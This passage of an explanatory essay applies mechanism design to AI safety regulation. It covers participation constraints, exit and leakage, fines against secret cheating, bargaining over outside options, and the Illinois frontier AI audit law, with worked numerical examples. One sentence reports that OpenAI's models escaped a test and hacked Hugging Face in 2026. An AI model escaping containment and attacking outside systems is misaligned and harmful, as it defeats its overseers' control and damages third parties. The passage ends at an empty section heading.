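# How strict AI rules can be when developers and states can leave

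## Why some rules hold only while staying beats leaving

Many safety rules for artificial intelligence apply to companies and governments that could avoid them. A developer can move its work abroad, a user can download a model that nobody supervises, and a business can buy from a supplier that doesn't follow the rules. This limits how strict a rule can be, because past some point those it is meant to bind do better by avoiding it. Finding that limit is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies what rules can achieve when the people they apply to pursue their own interests.

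On July 6, 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Both are frontier developers, companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and the auditor checks whether the company has done what the Act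 and its own plan require.

A developer just over the revenue line that dislikes the audit can either comply or leave Illinois. If it complies, it must pay the auditor, open its files and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may also lose some customers to suppliers that don't have to pay for an audit. To leave, it would have to stop serving Illinois customers as well as close any offices there, because the text that the state Senate passed covers large companies that "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois. A smaller company with an equally large model must still publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an audit. A company whose models all fall below the computing threshold has no obligations under the Act.

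An actor's outside option is the best thing it can do if it does not accept a rule. For this developer, that might be to stop selling in Illinois and keep selling everywhere else. The participation constraint is the condition that accepting the rule leaves the actor at least as well off as its outside option would. "Well off" has to cover lost contracts, the cost of moving staff, legal risk and the company's reputation, as well as this year's profit.

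The constraint can hold before an audit and fail afterward. Before training its next model, a company may expect the audit to go well and think the reputation is worth the fee. If the auditor then finds a fault, the same company may wish it had left. Economists distinguish a constraint that holds *ex ante*, based on expectations, from the more demanding one that holds *ex post*, once the facts are known. A safety rule that meets only the *ex ante* constraint is likely to lose members just after an audit finds a fault.

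Strictness is how much a rule demands, measured by the safety it requires and the cost of complying. A higher cost doesn't always mean more safety. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the Illinois bill, told a local news service that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company could faithfully carry out a poor plan, pass, and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Such a rule may cost a lot and add little safety, and the cost is what drives developers away. Still, there is a case for starting modestly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

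Making a rule stricter helps only while the participation constraint holds, meaning that those bound by the rule do at least as well by staying as by leaving. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical game to study laws that push developers to open up their models. In that game, a developer facing too demanding a rule keeps its model closed, and both players can end up worse off with no gain in openness.

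Even a rule that most actors accept can lose part of its effect when activity shifts to places or suppliers the rule does not reach. The share of the intended effect lost this way is called leakage. If a rule should prevent 100 unsafe releases and 30 of them happen elsewhere instead, leakage is 30 percent. The term comes from climate policy. *Leakage effect*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, uses the UN climate panel's definition, in which a fall in emissions in one jurisdiction is offset to some degree by an increase outside it, through changes in prices, production or trade. This can happen without any company moving. If a carbon price makes local steel more expensive, existing foreign mills sell more.

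### Four responses to a rule

A developer that objects to a rule may comply anyway, leave openly, cheat in secret, or lobby to weaken the rule. People often call the last three "evasion", though each needs a different response.

Illinois will let developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the federal standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's, a condition the California and New York laws lack. Developers therefore cannot avoid the audit by following a looser federal standard.

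Exit means openly leaving a rule's reach rather than staying and secretly breaking the rule. A company that stops selling in Illinois breaks no law, but if it stays and lies to the public about its safety measures, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the revenue threshold, the fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. A bigger fine would deter more cheating, but it would also make staying riskier for an honest company that fears making a mistake. Inspection helps prevent cheating but does not stop a company from leaving.

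Some conduct is neither clearly compliance nor clearly cheating. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models regulation as a game in which providers decide whether to take part. It shows that under a badly designed requirement, a provider with two failing models could get a licence by switching between them at random, even though neither model deserves one.

Lobbying can change the rule itself. California weakened SB 53, the 2025 law that Illinois built on, after pressure from the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In Illinois, the trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, as Dougherty reports, although large developers had said they would prefer one federal framework to a patchwork of state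 laws. They may get one, since Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Companies also sometimes lobby for stricter rules. In August 2026, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A company that already pays for precautions also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them.

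*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of the choice between leaving and lobbying. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain in the hope of repairing it, which he called voice. Exit is powerful, but it doesn't show why someone left. If a developer left Illinois without explanation, officials would have to guess whether the fee, the publication of the report or the vagueness of the standard had driven it out. Voice provides more information, as when TechNet explained its objections in testimony, but it takes effort and often requires people to organise, which is one reason trade groups exist.

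Hirschman saw that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. A legislator can judge a company's complaint on its merits when the company has nowhere else to go, but if it can leave, the legislator must also consider the jobs, tax revenue and services that would be lost, even when the complaint is weak. Lobbying gets much of its force from this threat of leaving. The threat works best while the company stays, since a developer that has left has less to bargain with and less reason to care about amendments. It is also easy to make, so a company with no intention of leaving can gain by suggesting that it might.

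Montesquieu and Adam Smith thought the ability to leave was a healthy check on government, because merchants who could move their capital would restrain rulers from arbitrary seizures. Hirschman agreed that the check could work but noted that poorer countries also lost capital when their governments attempted overdue reforms of land and taxation. The possibility of leaving restrains sensible rules as well as foolish ones, so a threat to leave doesn't show which kind a legislature has written.

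### Three exits

Developers can leave a jurisdiction by moving research, computing or legal headquarters, or by declining to build or sell there at all. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists such "regulatory flight" among the legal reasons why organisations abandon AI systems or never start them, alongside data protection, copyright and the fear of lawsuits. A developer that gives up a market loses its customers there. Developers can avoid this loss through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while still serving the same market. States can also refuse to join an international agreement, or quit it later, and then host developers who dislike its terms. Because there is no world government to stop them, a treaty on AI would have to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

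*Open weights.* An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it. Open weights give users a way to leave. A programmer who finds a supervised service too restrictive can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it on a private machine. The law may still apply to the original developer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, to "deploy" a model includes making it available for modification or copying, so a large company that publishes its weights for general use has deployed the model and takes on the duties that follow. But nobody audits the programmer who alters a copy at home, and neither the developer nor a later change in the law can recall that copy.

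Even when a developer stays where it is, its customers can leave. A bank that finds an audited model slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse its requests can buy from a company that the rule does not cover. Developers anticipate this, and it affects which rules they will accept. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google telling policymakers that "we are in a global AI competition" and that their decisions will determine the outcome. The paper treats the remark as an example of a wider belief that countries must sacrifice protective measures to keep up their speed. The remark is evidence of how companies argue, but it does not show how many customers would switch. Some developers build the same worry into their own safety policies through a competitor clause, which makes the company's commitments depend on what rivals do.

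### Where a rule applies and how harm adds up

How much a developer must give up to escape a rule depends on what makes the rule apply. A location-based rule applies to activity in a particular place. A factory can escape a town's noise limit, for example, by moving ten miles down the road, and it can still sell to the same shops. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells into a market, wherever they are based. A toymaker who moves abroad must still meet a country's toy safety standards or lose its customers there. Regulatory arbitrage therefore works far better against the noise limit than against the toy standard.

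The Illinois Act covers both developing a model in the state and deploying one there. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that California, New York and Illinois have together set a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will serve those states anyway. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, but only about 20 percent of the population. That market gives developers a strong reason to accept the requirements that all three laws share. But only Illinois requires an annual audit, and a developer could avoid it by leaving Illinois and staying in the other two states.

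How much damage an exit does depends on the kind of harm. Additive harm grows in proportion to the number of unsafe actors. Car exhaust is additive, so if nine drivers in ten fit a filter, the air improves a great deal whatever the tenth does. Weakest-link harm depends on the least safe actor, so one outsider can undo everyone else's care. If one resident of a block of flats props open the shared street door, every flat is exposed to burglars. The distinction goes back to Hirshleifer (1983), who observed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the amount of a public good available to a community need not be the sum of its members' contributions. Sometimes it is the smallest contribution, so any one member can limit the amount available to everyone.

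Suppose ten developers each cause 10 units of harm when no rule applies. A mild rule cuts each one's harm to 7, and all ten accept it. A strict rule cuts it to 2, but one developer leaves and keeps causing 10. If the harms add up, the total is 70 under the mild rule and 28 under the strict rule, so the strict rule is better even though one developer left. If the overall harm instead equals that of the least safe developer, it is 7 under the mild rule and 10 under the strict rule, the same as with no rule.

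Many AI harms fall between these extremes. Bad medical advice from chatbots is close to additive. Help with a biological weapon is closer to the weakest-link case, since an attacker needs only one model that will help. Even then, an outsider's model adds to the danger only if it is capable enough to help and the attacker can get access to it.

This suggests that whoever writes such a rule should first calculate the limit, meaning how much burden the rule could place on each actor before leaving becomes the better option. To make that calculation accurate, the designer needs to measure each exit separately, because the cost of relocating a laboratory doesn't indicate how good downloadable models are or how loyal customers are. If the limit is too low for the harm in question, the designer can try to raise it by making staying worth more or leaving worth less. The designer should set the rule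 last, because otherwise they will have to learn the limit from the companies, which gain by understating it.

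## How to calculate the strictest rule that will hold

Suppose a state's market is worth $50 million a year to a developer before compliance costs. If the developer left and put the same staff to work elsewhere, it could earn $38 million a year. It therefore gains $12 million a year by staying, so it will accept a safety rule that costs $10 million a year but leave over one that costs $15 million. An official who looked only at the $50 million would overestimate the highest cost the developer will accept by a factor of about four.

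In symbols, let B be the value of staying before compliance costs, O the outside option, and c(s) the cost of complying with a rule of strictness s. The participation constraint is then

B − O ≥ c(s)

and the strictest rule this developer will accept is the one whose cost equals B − O.

Developers differ, and officials can't see most of the differences. Economists bundle a company's private facts, such as its costs and its prospects abroad, into its "type", written θ. Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, write the condition for companies to stay as U(θ) ≥ Û(θ) for every θ, where U(θ) is what a company of that type gets under the rule and Û(θ) is what it gets outside. If the condition must hold for every θ, the company with the least reason to stay limits how strict the rule can be for all the others. A designer who can tolerate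 some departures should look for the strictness that leaves the least total harm, including the harm caused by companies that leave.

### A worked example

Let developers' gains from staying run evenly from 0 to 1, so that a tenth of them gain less than 0.1 and half gain less than 0.5. A rule of strictness s costs each developer s². This makes the first precautions cheap and the last ones expensive: going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the cost, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A developer leaves if the cost exceeds its gain, so the share that leaves is also s². Each developer that stays causes harm of 1 − s, and each one that leaves causes harm of h. Total harm is

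(1 − s²)(1 − s) + s²h

With no rule, s is 0, everyone stays and harm is 1.

When h = 1, a developer that leaves behaves as it would under no rule. Tightening the rule a little makes every remaining developer slightly safer, but it also pushes a few more out. At low strictness the improvement is larger, because nearly all developers are still inside and the rule had made those that leave only slightly safer. Harm is lowest where the two effects balance, at s = 1/√3, or about 0.58. At that strictness, a third of developers leave and harm falls from 1 to about 0.62. An official who took any departure as proof that the rule was too strict would therefore make it too lenient.

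Developers that leave may do more harm than h = 1 assumes, because they may also escape duties they used to follow, such as incident reporting, or drop precautions they once took voluntarily. With h = 2, the best strictness falls to 1/3, a ninth of developers leave, and harm is about 0.81. The rule would have cut harm by 0.33 if nobody had left, but it cuts harm by only 0.19. Leakage is therefore 44 percent, compared with 33 percent when h was 1, even though fewer developers leave.

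Guessing h wrongly increases harm, and guessing too low increases it more than guessing too high. A designer who assumes h = 2 when it is really 1 will choose a strictness of 1/3, which leads to harm of 0.70 instead of the 0.62 that a correct guess would give. One who assumes h = 1 when it is really 2 will choose 0.58, which leads to harm of 0.95 instead of 0.81. When h is 2, any strictness above about 0.62 does more harm than having no rule.

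If the designer insists that nobody leave, the strictest rule that will hold is s = 0, because some developers gain almost nothing from staying and any cost will make them leave.

These results depend on how gains are spread across developers. If every developer gained exactly 0.5, the same average as before, all of them would accept any strictness up to 0.71. Harm at that level would be only 0.29, but all of them would leave if the rule were slightly stricter. The example also ignores what the rule costs developers. If the designer counts compliance costs and the gains that leavers give up, and weighs them equally with harm, the best strictness with h = 1 drops from 0.58 to about 0.36. People may therefore agree about who will leave but disagree about how strict the rule should be, because they weigh developers' losses against harm differently.

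Now suppose the harm is weakest-link, meaning that any departure cancels the whole benefit. Every strictness above zero drives someone out and returns harm to 1, so no rule of this kind helps. With a small number of developers, a rule can help a little, because they might all have good reasons to stay. For ten developers whose gains fall at random between 0 and 1, the best strictness is about 0.22. There is a 61 percent chance that all ten accept it, and expected harm is 0.87.

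If everyone's gain from staying rises by 0.25, perhaps through public contracts, gains run from 0.25 to 1.25, and nobody leaves until the cost passes 0.25, at a strictness of 0.5. With additive harm and h = 1, the best strictness rises to about 0.65 and harm falls to about 0.46. In the weakest-link case, the best strictness is 0.5 and harm is 0.5. The added gain cuts harm by about 0.15 in the additive case and by 0.5 in the weakest-link case, so it helps more when a single departure would undo the rule's benefit.

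The gain from staying may also depend on the rule itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies a game in which two companies invest in producing the same AI technology. In some cases, a rule makes the technology safer and leaves both companies better off than they would be with no rule. Each would invest more in safety if it could count on the other to do the same, and the rule commits them both. But the paper also shows that a weak rule can make the technology less safe, so a designer can't assume that every rule brings this benefit.

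If gains again run from 0 to 1 and each unit of strictness adds 0.25 to everyone's gain, the best strictness under additive harm with h = 1 is 2/3. This is higher than when the designer added a fixed 0.25 to everyone's gain, but harm is also higher, at about 0.52, because more developers leave.

| Gain from staying | Kind of harm | h | Best strictness | Share leaving | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
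| 0 to 1 | Additive | 1 | 0.58 | 1/3 | 0.62 |
| 0 to 1 | Additive | 2 | 0.33 | 1/9 | 0.81 |
| 0 to 1 | Weakest-link | 1 | 0 | None | 1 |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | Additive | 1 | 0.65 | 1/6 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | Additive | 2 | 0.50 | None | 0.50 |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | Weakest-link | 1 | 0.50 | None | 0.50 |
| 0 to 1, plus s/4 | Additive | 1 | 0.67 | 5/18 | 0.52 |
| 0 to 1, plus s/4 | Weakest-link | 1 | 0.25 | None | 0.75 |

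In the fifth row, the best rule is the strictest one that everybody accepts, even though the harm is additive. Leavers are so harmful there that the harm from losing even a few outweighs the benefit of a stricter rule.

In this example a developer's gain doesn't depend on how many others stay. It often does in treaty models, where a state's reason to join can weaken as others join.

### Adding secret cheating

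A developer can also stay and break the rule in secret. Let V be its gain from being inside before compliance costs, C the compliance cost that a cheat avoids, and F the fine. A cheat has a chance p of having to pay the fine, and an honest company has a smaller chance e of having to pay it by mistake. On average, the developer's three choices are worth:

- V − C − eF if it stays and complies
- V − pF if it stays and cheats
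- 0 if it leaves

A developer prefers honesty to cheating when (p − e)F ≥ C, which sets a minimum fine, and prefers honesty to leaving when V − C − eF ≥ 0, which sets a maximum. With C = 4, e = 0.05, p = 0.4 and V = 10, the fine must lie between about 11 and 120. The developer cheats if the fine is lower, and an honest developer would rather leave than risk an undeserved fine if it is higher.

If V is only 5, the ceiling drops to 20 while the floor stays at 11. Officials can study the compliance cost and the quality of inspections, which the floor depends on, but they mostly have to guess the gain from staying, which the ceiling depends on. A fine a little above the floor, such as 15, is therefore safer than a fine of 100, which would work if V were 10 but would drive out every developer whose V is 5.

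Suppose inspections then get worse, so p falls to 0.1 while V stays at 5. The fine must now be at least 80 to deter cheating but at most 20 to keep honest companies from leaving, so no fine works. The developer cheats if the fine is below 50 and leaves if it is higher.

Combining the two conditions gives the highest compliance cost that any fine can support:

C ≤ V(1 − e/p)

With V = 10, e = 0.05 and p = 0.4, the rule can cost up to 8.75. With p = 0.1, it can cost only up to 5. If inspectors never fined an honest company, the rule could cost up to 10, the limit set by the original participation constraint. Mistaken fines therefore reduce how strict a rule can be, and better inspections can make up for this but higher fines can't.

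The formula assumes that companies care only about average results and that a fine is all they lose when caught. With the detection rates in the first example, Illinois's $1 million maximum fine for a first violation would deter only cheating that saves less than $350,000. If a company also expected to lose customers over a scandal, a smaller fine could deter it. But an honest company that inspectors wrongly accused might lose customers too.

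### Screening out providers that fail

The calculation of the fine takes p and e as given, but they depend on what officials test and how. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* examines when a test-based scheme can keep every non-compliant provider out of a market while every compliant one chooses to enter. Regulators in the model can see how a provider's service performs on a sample of test cases, but not its code or training data. The test results are always a little unreliable.

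Each provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence limits what the provider can charge, depending on its test results, up to a fixed cap. No licence may let a non-compliant provider earn back its fee on average, and every compliant provider must have at least one licence that earns it more than the fee. Providers then sort themselves by deciding whether to enter, so nobody has to catch the non-compliant ones.

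The paper proves that such a scheme exists if and only if any random mixture of failing services also counts as failing. More precisely, the set of failing test distributions must be closed and convex. To see why, suppose a rule requires a medical chatbot to be right more than 80 percent of the time for men and also for women. One model scores 95 percent for men and 70 percent for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each question to one of the two models at random scores 82.5 percent for both groups and passes.

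If neither model can earn back the fee on its own, a random mixture of the two can't either, because its average income is the average of theirs. So a scheme that keeps out both failing models must also keep out the mixture, even though the mixture meets the standard. But if every mixture of failing services also fails, the regulator can always find a way to score the evidence that rewards a given compliant provider without letting any failing provider earn back the fee.

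The paper treats the mixture as a way around the rule, but one could object that patients of both sexes get right answers 82.5 percent of the time, which is what the rule required. The regulator has to decide whether the standard applies to each model or to the service as a whole, which many laws leave unclear.

The theorem is a problem for checklists. A provider that fails any item on a checklist fails overall, but two providers that fail different items can often be mixed into one that passes everything. A regulator could ban all the mixtures too, but that would keep out some compliant providers. It could instead replace the checklist with a weighted average, but in the chatbot example an equal weighting gives both original models 82.5 percent, so both would now pass an 80 percent standard. Raising the standard to 90 percent would keep them out, but it would also keep out a model that scored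 85 percent for each group.

The fee and the cap also determine how reliable the test must be. If a licence pays the full cap to a provider that passes and nothing to one that fails, a provider gains on average by entering when its chance of passing is greater than the fee divided by the cap. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the figures in one of the paper's experiments, that threshold is 6 percent. To deter providers that don't meet the standard, the test must therefore wrongly pass them no more than 6 percent of the time. In a more valuable market with the same fee, providers would enter with a smaller chance of passing, so the test would have to be more accurate.

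That experiment used photographs of birds. In the training pictures, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. After 300 samples to set up the test, the licence of a model trained to avoid this mistake grew to the cap, while a model without that training never earned back its fee. A second experiment simulated a fairness rule that limited the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions to 0.6. The test slightly overstated the gaps, and providers took part only once their true gap had fallen to about 0.45. The scheme kept out bad providers but also discouraged some acceptable ones.

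This calculation assumes that providers know how their own services perform, care only about average profit, and aren't affected by what other providers do. It also assumes that a provider earns nothing if it stays out. If a compliant provider could earn 20 elsewhere, its licence would have to earn it the fee plus 20, so it might stay out even when the calculation predicts that it would join. The calculation also treats a provider that stays out as harmless, so a developer that fails the test and then publishes its model's weights would count as a success.

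### When an outside option changes a bargain

Governments often negotiate a rule's terms with developers, who bring up their outside options. An outside option should win a developer better terms only if it is worth more than the developer would get without it. Suppose a developer's presence creates $10 million a year to divide between the developer and the government. If the two are equally patient and can exchange offers quickly, they will settle on about $5 million each. If the developer could earn $3 million elsewhere, it still gets $5 million, because leaving would cost it $2 million and the government knows that. If it could earn $6 million elsewhere, it gets $6 million and the government keeps $4 million.

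This is the outside option principle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) laid the groundwork by analysing two reasons bargainers agree, impatience and the risk that talks break down. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton worked out the exact result, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out. Two people take turns proposing how to split a dollar, and a dollar received one round later is worth only δ today. The first to propose gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ), or about 53 cents and 47 cents when δ = 0.9. If the second person could get more than 47 cents elsewhere, his share is exactly what he could get elsewhere. Otherwise his outside option makes no difference.

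A common shortcut gives a different answer because it first grants the developer the value of its outside option and then splits the rest equally. An option worth $3 million then brings the developer $6.5 million. Binmore and colleagues note that models of wage negotiations often work this way. A government that used the shortcut would concede $1.5 million a year in response to a threat the developer had no reason to carry out.

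Income during the talks does matter. If the developer keeps earning $2 million a year under the old rules until the talks end, while the government gets nothing, the developer's share rises from $5 million to $6 million. A smaller sum received during the talks can therefore help the developer more in the negotiation than a larger sum it could get only by moving abroad. Interim safeguards that reduce its income during the talks would weaken its position.

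If the government announces a rule and the developer can only accept it or leave, the developer's bargaining share no longer limits how much the rule can take. If the developer's outside option is worth $3 million, the rule could take up to $7 million of the $10 million before the developer left, compared with $5 million in a negotiation. Lobbying tends to turn an announced rule into a negotiated one.

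The principle assumes that a developer can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer, so the government always has a last chance to keep it. Binmore and colleagues report that if a bargainer can instead leave as soon as the other side rejects his own offer, several outcomes are possible, and in some of them a threat to leave works even when his alternative is poor. With three bargainers instead of two, almost any division can result. Talks between a legislature and several developers may well be closer to the three-bargainer case.

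People don't follow the theory closely either. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the risk of breakdown and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the predictions, and bargainers often wasted part of what they could have shared. Those without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicts. Still, where the theory predicted a difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ in the same direction. That supports using the principle to judge which threats deserve more weight, but not to calculate the exact size of a concession.

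### When outside options differ between developers

A developer leaves when its outside option is worth more than staying under the rule. Designers often assume instead that the company with the highest compliance costs will leave first. Suppose a market is worth 10 to each of three developers, and a rule costs them 2, 4 and 6. Staying is then worth 8, 6 and 4. If their outside options are worth 5, 7 and 1, the second developer leaves and the third stays, despite having the highest costs.

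The designer could offer the middle developer a discount of 1, but officials can't see anyone's outside option, so the other two will claim the same discount. Either everyone gets it, or the designer has to attach conditions that only the middle developer would accept. Economists therefore look for a menu of options in which each type of company will choose the option meant for it.

*Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) began the study of menus for companies whose outside options differ. A regulated company is normally tempted only to exaggerate its costs to get easier terms. But suppose officials know that companies with high compliance costs also tend to have poor prospects elsewhere. A company that claims high costs is then also admitting that it would stay for very little, so it has a reason to understate them too.

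Lewis and Sappington studied companies whose fixed costs were lower when their unit costs were higher. Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, explain that companies with low unit costs are then tempted to overstate them, while those with high unit costs are tempted to understate them. The best menu asks some companies for more than would be efficient and others for less. It offers identical terms to a range of companies in the middle, one of which makes no profit. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, found more generally that companies in the middle may gain nothing from taking part, or that the best contract may leave them out altogether. A designer who checks only whether the most and least burdened companies will stay can therefore miss the ones on the edge of leaving.

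These results need strong assumptions: each company has just one hidden characteristic, officials know how common each value of it is and how it relates to the outside option, and they can pay companies as well as regulate them. When the assumptions hold, officials can also calculate where help would do the most good. Martimort and Stole describe a weight on each type's participation constraint, which measures how much officials would gain if that type's outside option became slightly worse. The weight is zero for a company that is already clearly better off staying.

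Being able to pay companies can reverse the usual advice to go easy on those that might leave. In *Think global, act local! A mechanism for global commons and mobile firms*, Ahlvik and Liski (2019) model a government that sets a carbon price and can compensate companies, but doesn't know what it would cost each of them to cut emissions or move abroad. They prove that the best carbon price is higher when companies can move than when they can't. If companies can't move, the government keeps the price down to avoid overpaying those that can cut emissions cheaply. If they can move, the overpayment becomes useful because it persuades those same companies to stay. A low price mainly helps companies that would keep polluting wherever they were, and their location hardly matters to the climate. The best policy still lets some companies leave, because keeping them all would cost too much public money.

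*Global Externalities, Local Policies, and Firm Selection* (Ahlvik and Liski, 2021) covers five sectors that produce 62 percent of the industrial emissions in the EU's carbon market. It estimates that the best carbon prices for these sectors are 17 to 29 percent higher than they would be if companies couldn't move. Leakage is between 2 and 17 percent, depending on the sector.

In the worked example, by contrast, the possibility of exit made the best rule milder. If nobody could leave, the designer would choose a strictness of 1 and eliminate the harm. Exit had this effect because the rule was the designer's only tool. Ahlvik and Liski accept that a government with only a carbon tax has to lower it to keep mobile companies. Their argument for a higher price therefore applies to AI only where a government is willing to pay developers for staying and being safe.

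It also matters whether the companies that can comply cheaply can also move easily. If they can, the best price can rise above the full social cost of emissions, because these are the companies most worth keeping. If they are the least mobile, they will stay anyway, and the government can set the price almost as though nobody could move. Evidence from manufacturing is mixed. Studies of American data and of the EU carbon market suggest that companies with low pollution-control costs move more easily, while Ahlvik and Liski, working with Ralf Martin on a European survey of companies, found the opposite. A regulator of frontier developers would have to find out whether the companies with the strongest safety teams could also move most easily.

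## How to test a developer's threat to move elsewhere

When a developer says a rule will drive it away, officials can't see how good its alternatives are, but they can check much of the claim against public facts. They should ask what the company would move, whether the rule would still apply afterwards, what the move would cost, which government would receive the company, and whether it has left other places over similar rules.

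### What would move

A company that leaves might change its legal seat, move its staff, train its models elsewhere or stop selling. Whether any of these frees it from a rule depends on what makes the rule apply.

| What the company moves | Rule for companies incorporated in the state | Rule for models trained in the state | Rule for models sold in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | No longer applies | Still applies | Still applies |
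| Staff | Still applies | Depends on the wording | Still applies |
| Training | Still applies | No longer applies | Still applies |
| Sales | Still applies | Still applies | No longer applies |

A company that reincorporated in another state to avoid a rule on sales would pay legal fees and still be bound by the rule, so officials can ignore that threat. If it stopped selling in the state, it would escape the rule but lose its customers there. To escape some rules, such as the Illinois Act, a developer would have to stop both working and selling in the state.

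A rule's wording matters most for staff, because a model's engineers may work in one state while the computers that train it are in another. A rule on training should state which of these locations counts. Officials should also ask the company which provision it objects to and whether it would stay if they removed that provision. If the company can't name one, they have little reason to think a concession would stop it from leaving.

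### What moving costs

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes the contest between governments and technology companies as a game with three steps. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory, where it can inspect and enforce most cheaply. Companies then comply, withdraw or evade the rules through regulatory arbitrage. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules to conduct abroad.

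The game can end in four ways. The government may decide not to regulate, because the technology seems harmless or because policing evasion would cost too much. All companies may comply. Some may comply while others evade, and the government tolerates the evasion. Or companies may withdraw from the market, because evasion is too expensive or because they expect the government to stop it.

Google avoided liability under European copyright law for Google Books by scanning the books in the United States. European copyright law covers only copying that takes place in Europe. In the United States, Google could argue that the copying was fair use, a defence that American copyright law allows, and it won that argument in court. Scanning was the only step that could have made Google liable, so it could do the scanning outside Europe and still offer the service to Europeans.

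An AI developer may be able to do the same. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. While the question remains open, developers have a reason to train their models elsewhere and sell them in Europe.

Even so, Lancieri and colleagues think that evasion is relatively rare, including among companies that sell digital goods, which are much easier to supply from a distance than cars or building materials. They attribute this partly to companies knowing how governments can respond. In 2018, for example, Congress required American companies to hand over data stored overseas, after a court had ruled that Microsoft didn't have to. Lancieri and colleagues are giving their impression of how rare evasion is, and they don't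 count how often companies move.

The prospect that a government will extend its rule to training abroad can keep a developer at home. Suppose a rule costs a developer $30 million a year, and it could avoid this by moving its training abroad for a one-off cost of $200 million. At a discount rate of 10 percent, saving $30 million every year is worth 30/0.10, or $300 million today, so the move pays. Now suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that the government extends the rule and ends the savings for good. That chance works like an addition to the discount rate, so the savings are worth about 30/(0.10 + 0.05), or $200 million, which is no more than the cost of the move.

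By the same calculation, officials should take a threat seriously when the developer is about to build a new data centre anyway, because building it abroad might add only $20 million to the cost. The move would then pay even if the government had a one-in-two chance of acting each year, since the savings would still be worth up to $50 million. Officials should therefore look more closely at a company's next investment than at the offices it already has.

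### Where the company would go, and whether it has gone before

A company also needs somewhere to go. In the international version of the game, companies can encourage a government to keep its rules light by sharing what they gain from evasion with it when they move there. Lancieri and colleagues point to Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Ireland gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore some of the costs, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with their own incentives. A threat to leave is stronger if a particular government offers such terms, has the electricity, chips and engineers that a frontier developer needs, and is not preparing a similar rule.

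When governments respond to each other as well as to companies, four outcomes are possible: different local rules may coexist, governments may agree on common rules, companies may adopt one large market's rules everywhere, or each government may insist on its own rules whatever the cost to business. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly the last outcome, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. A developer that leaves one strict jurisdiction may therefore face different demands in the next, which makes leaving less attractive.

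If a company has threatened to leave before and then stayed, it may have been bluffing, or the government may have given way, so officials learn most from cases in which the government refused to change the rule. Google and Meta have pulled services out of countries including China, Russia and Canada rather than comply with local requirements, according to Lancieri and colleagues. A threat from either to withdraw a product therefore deserves more weight than the same threat from a company that has never withdrawn one. But withdrawing a product is much easier than moving a laboratory, so a company's record on one is poor evidence of what it would do about the other.

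### Threats to leave the European Union

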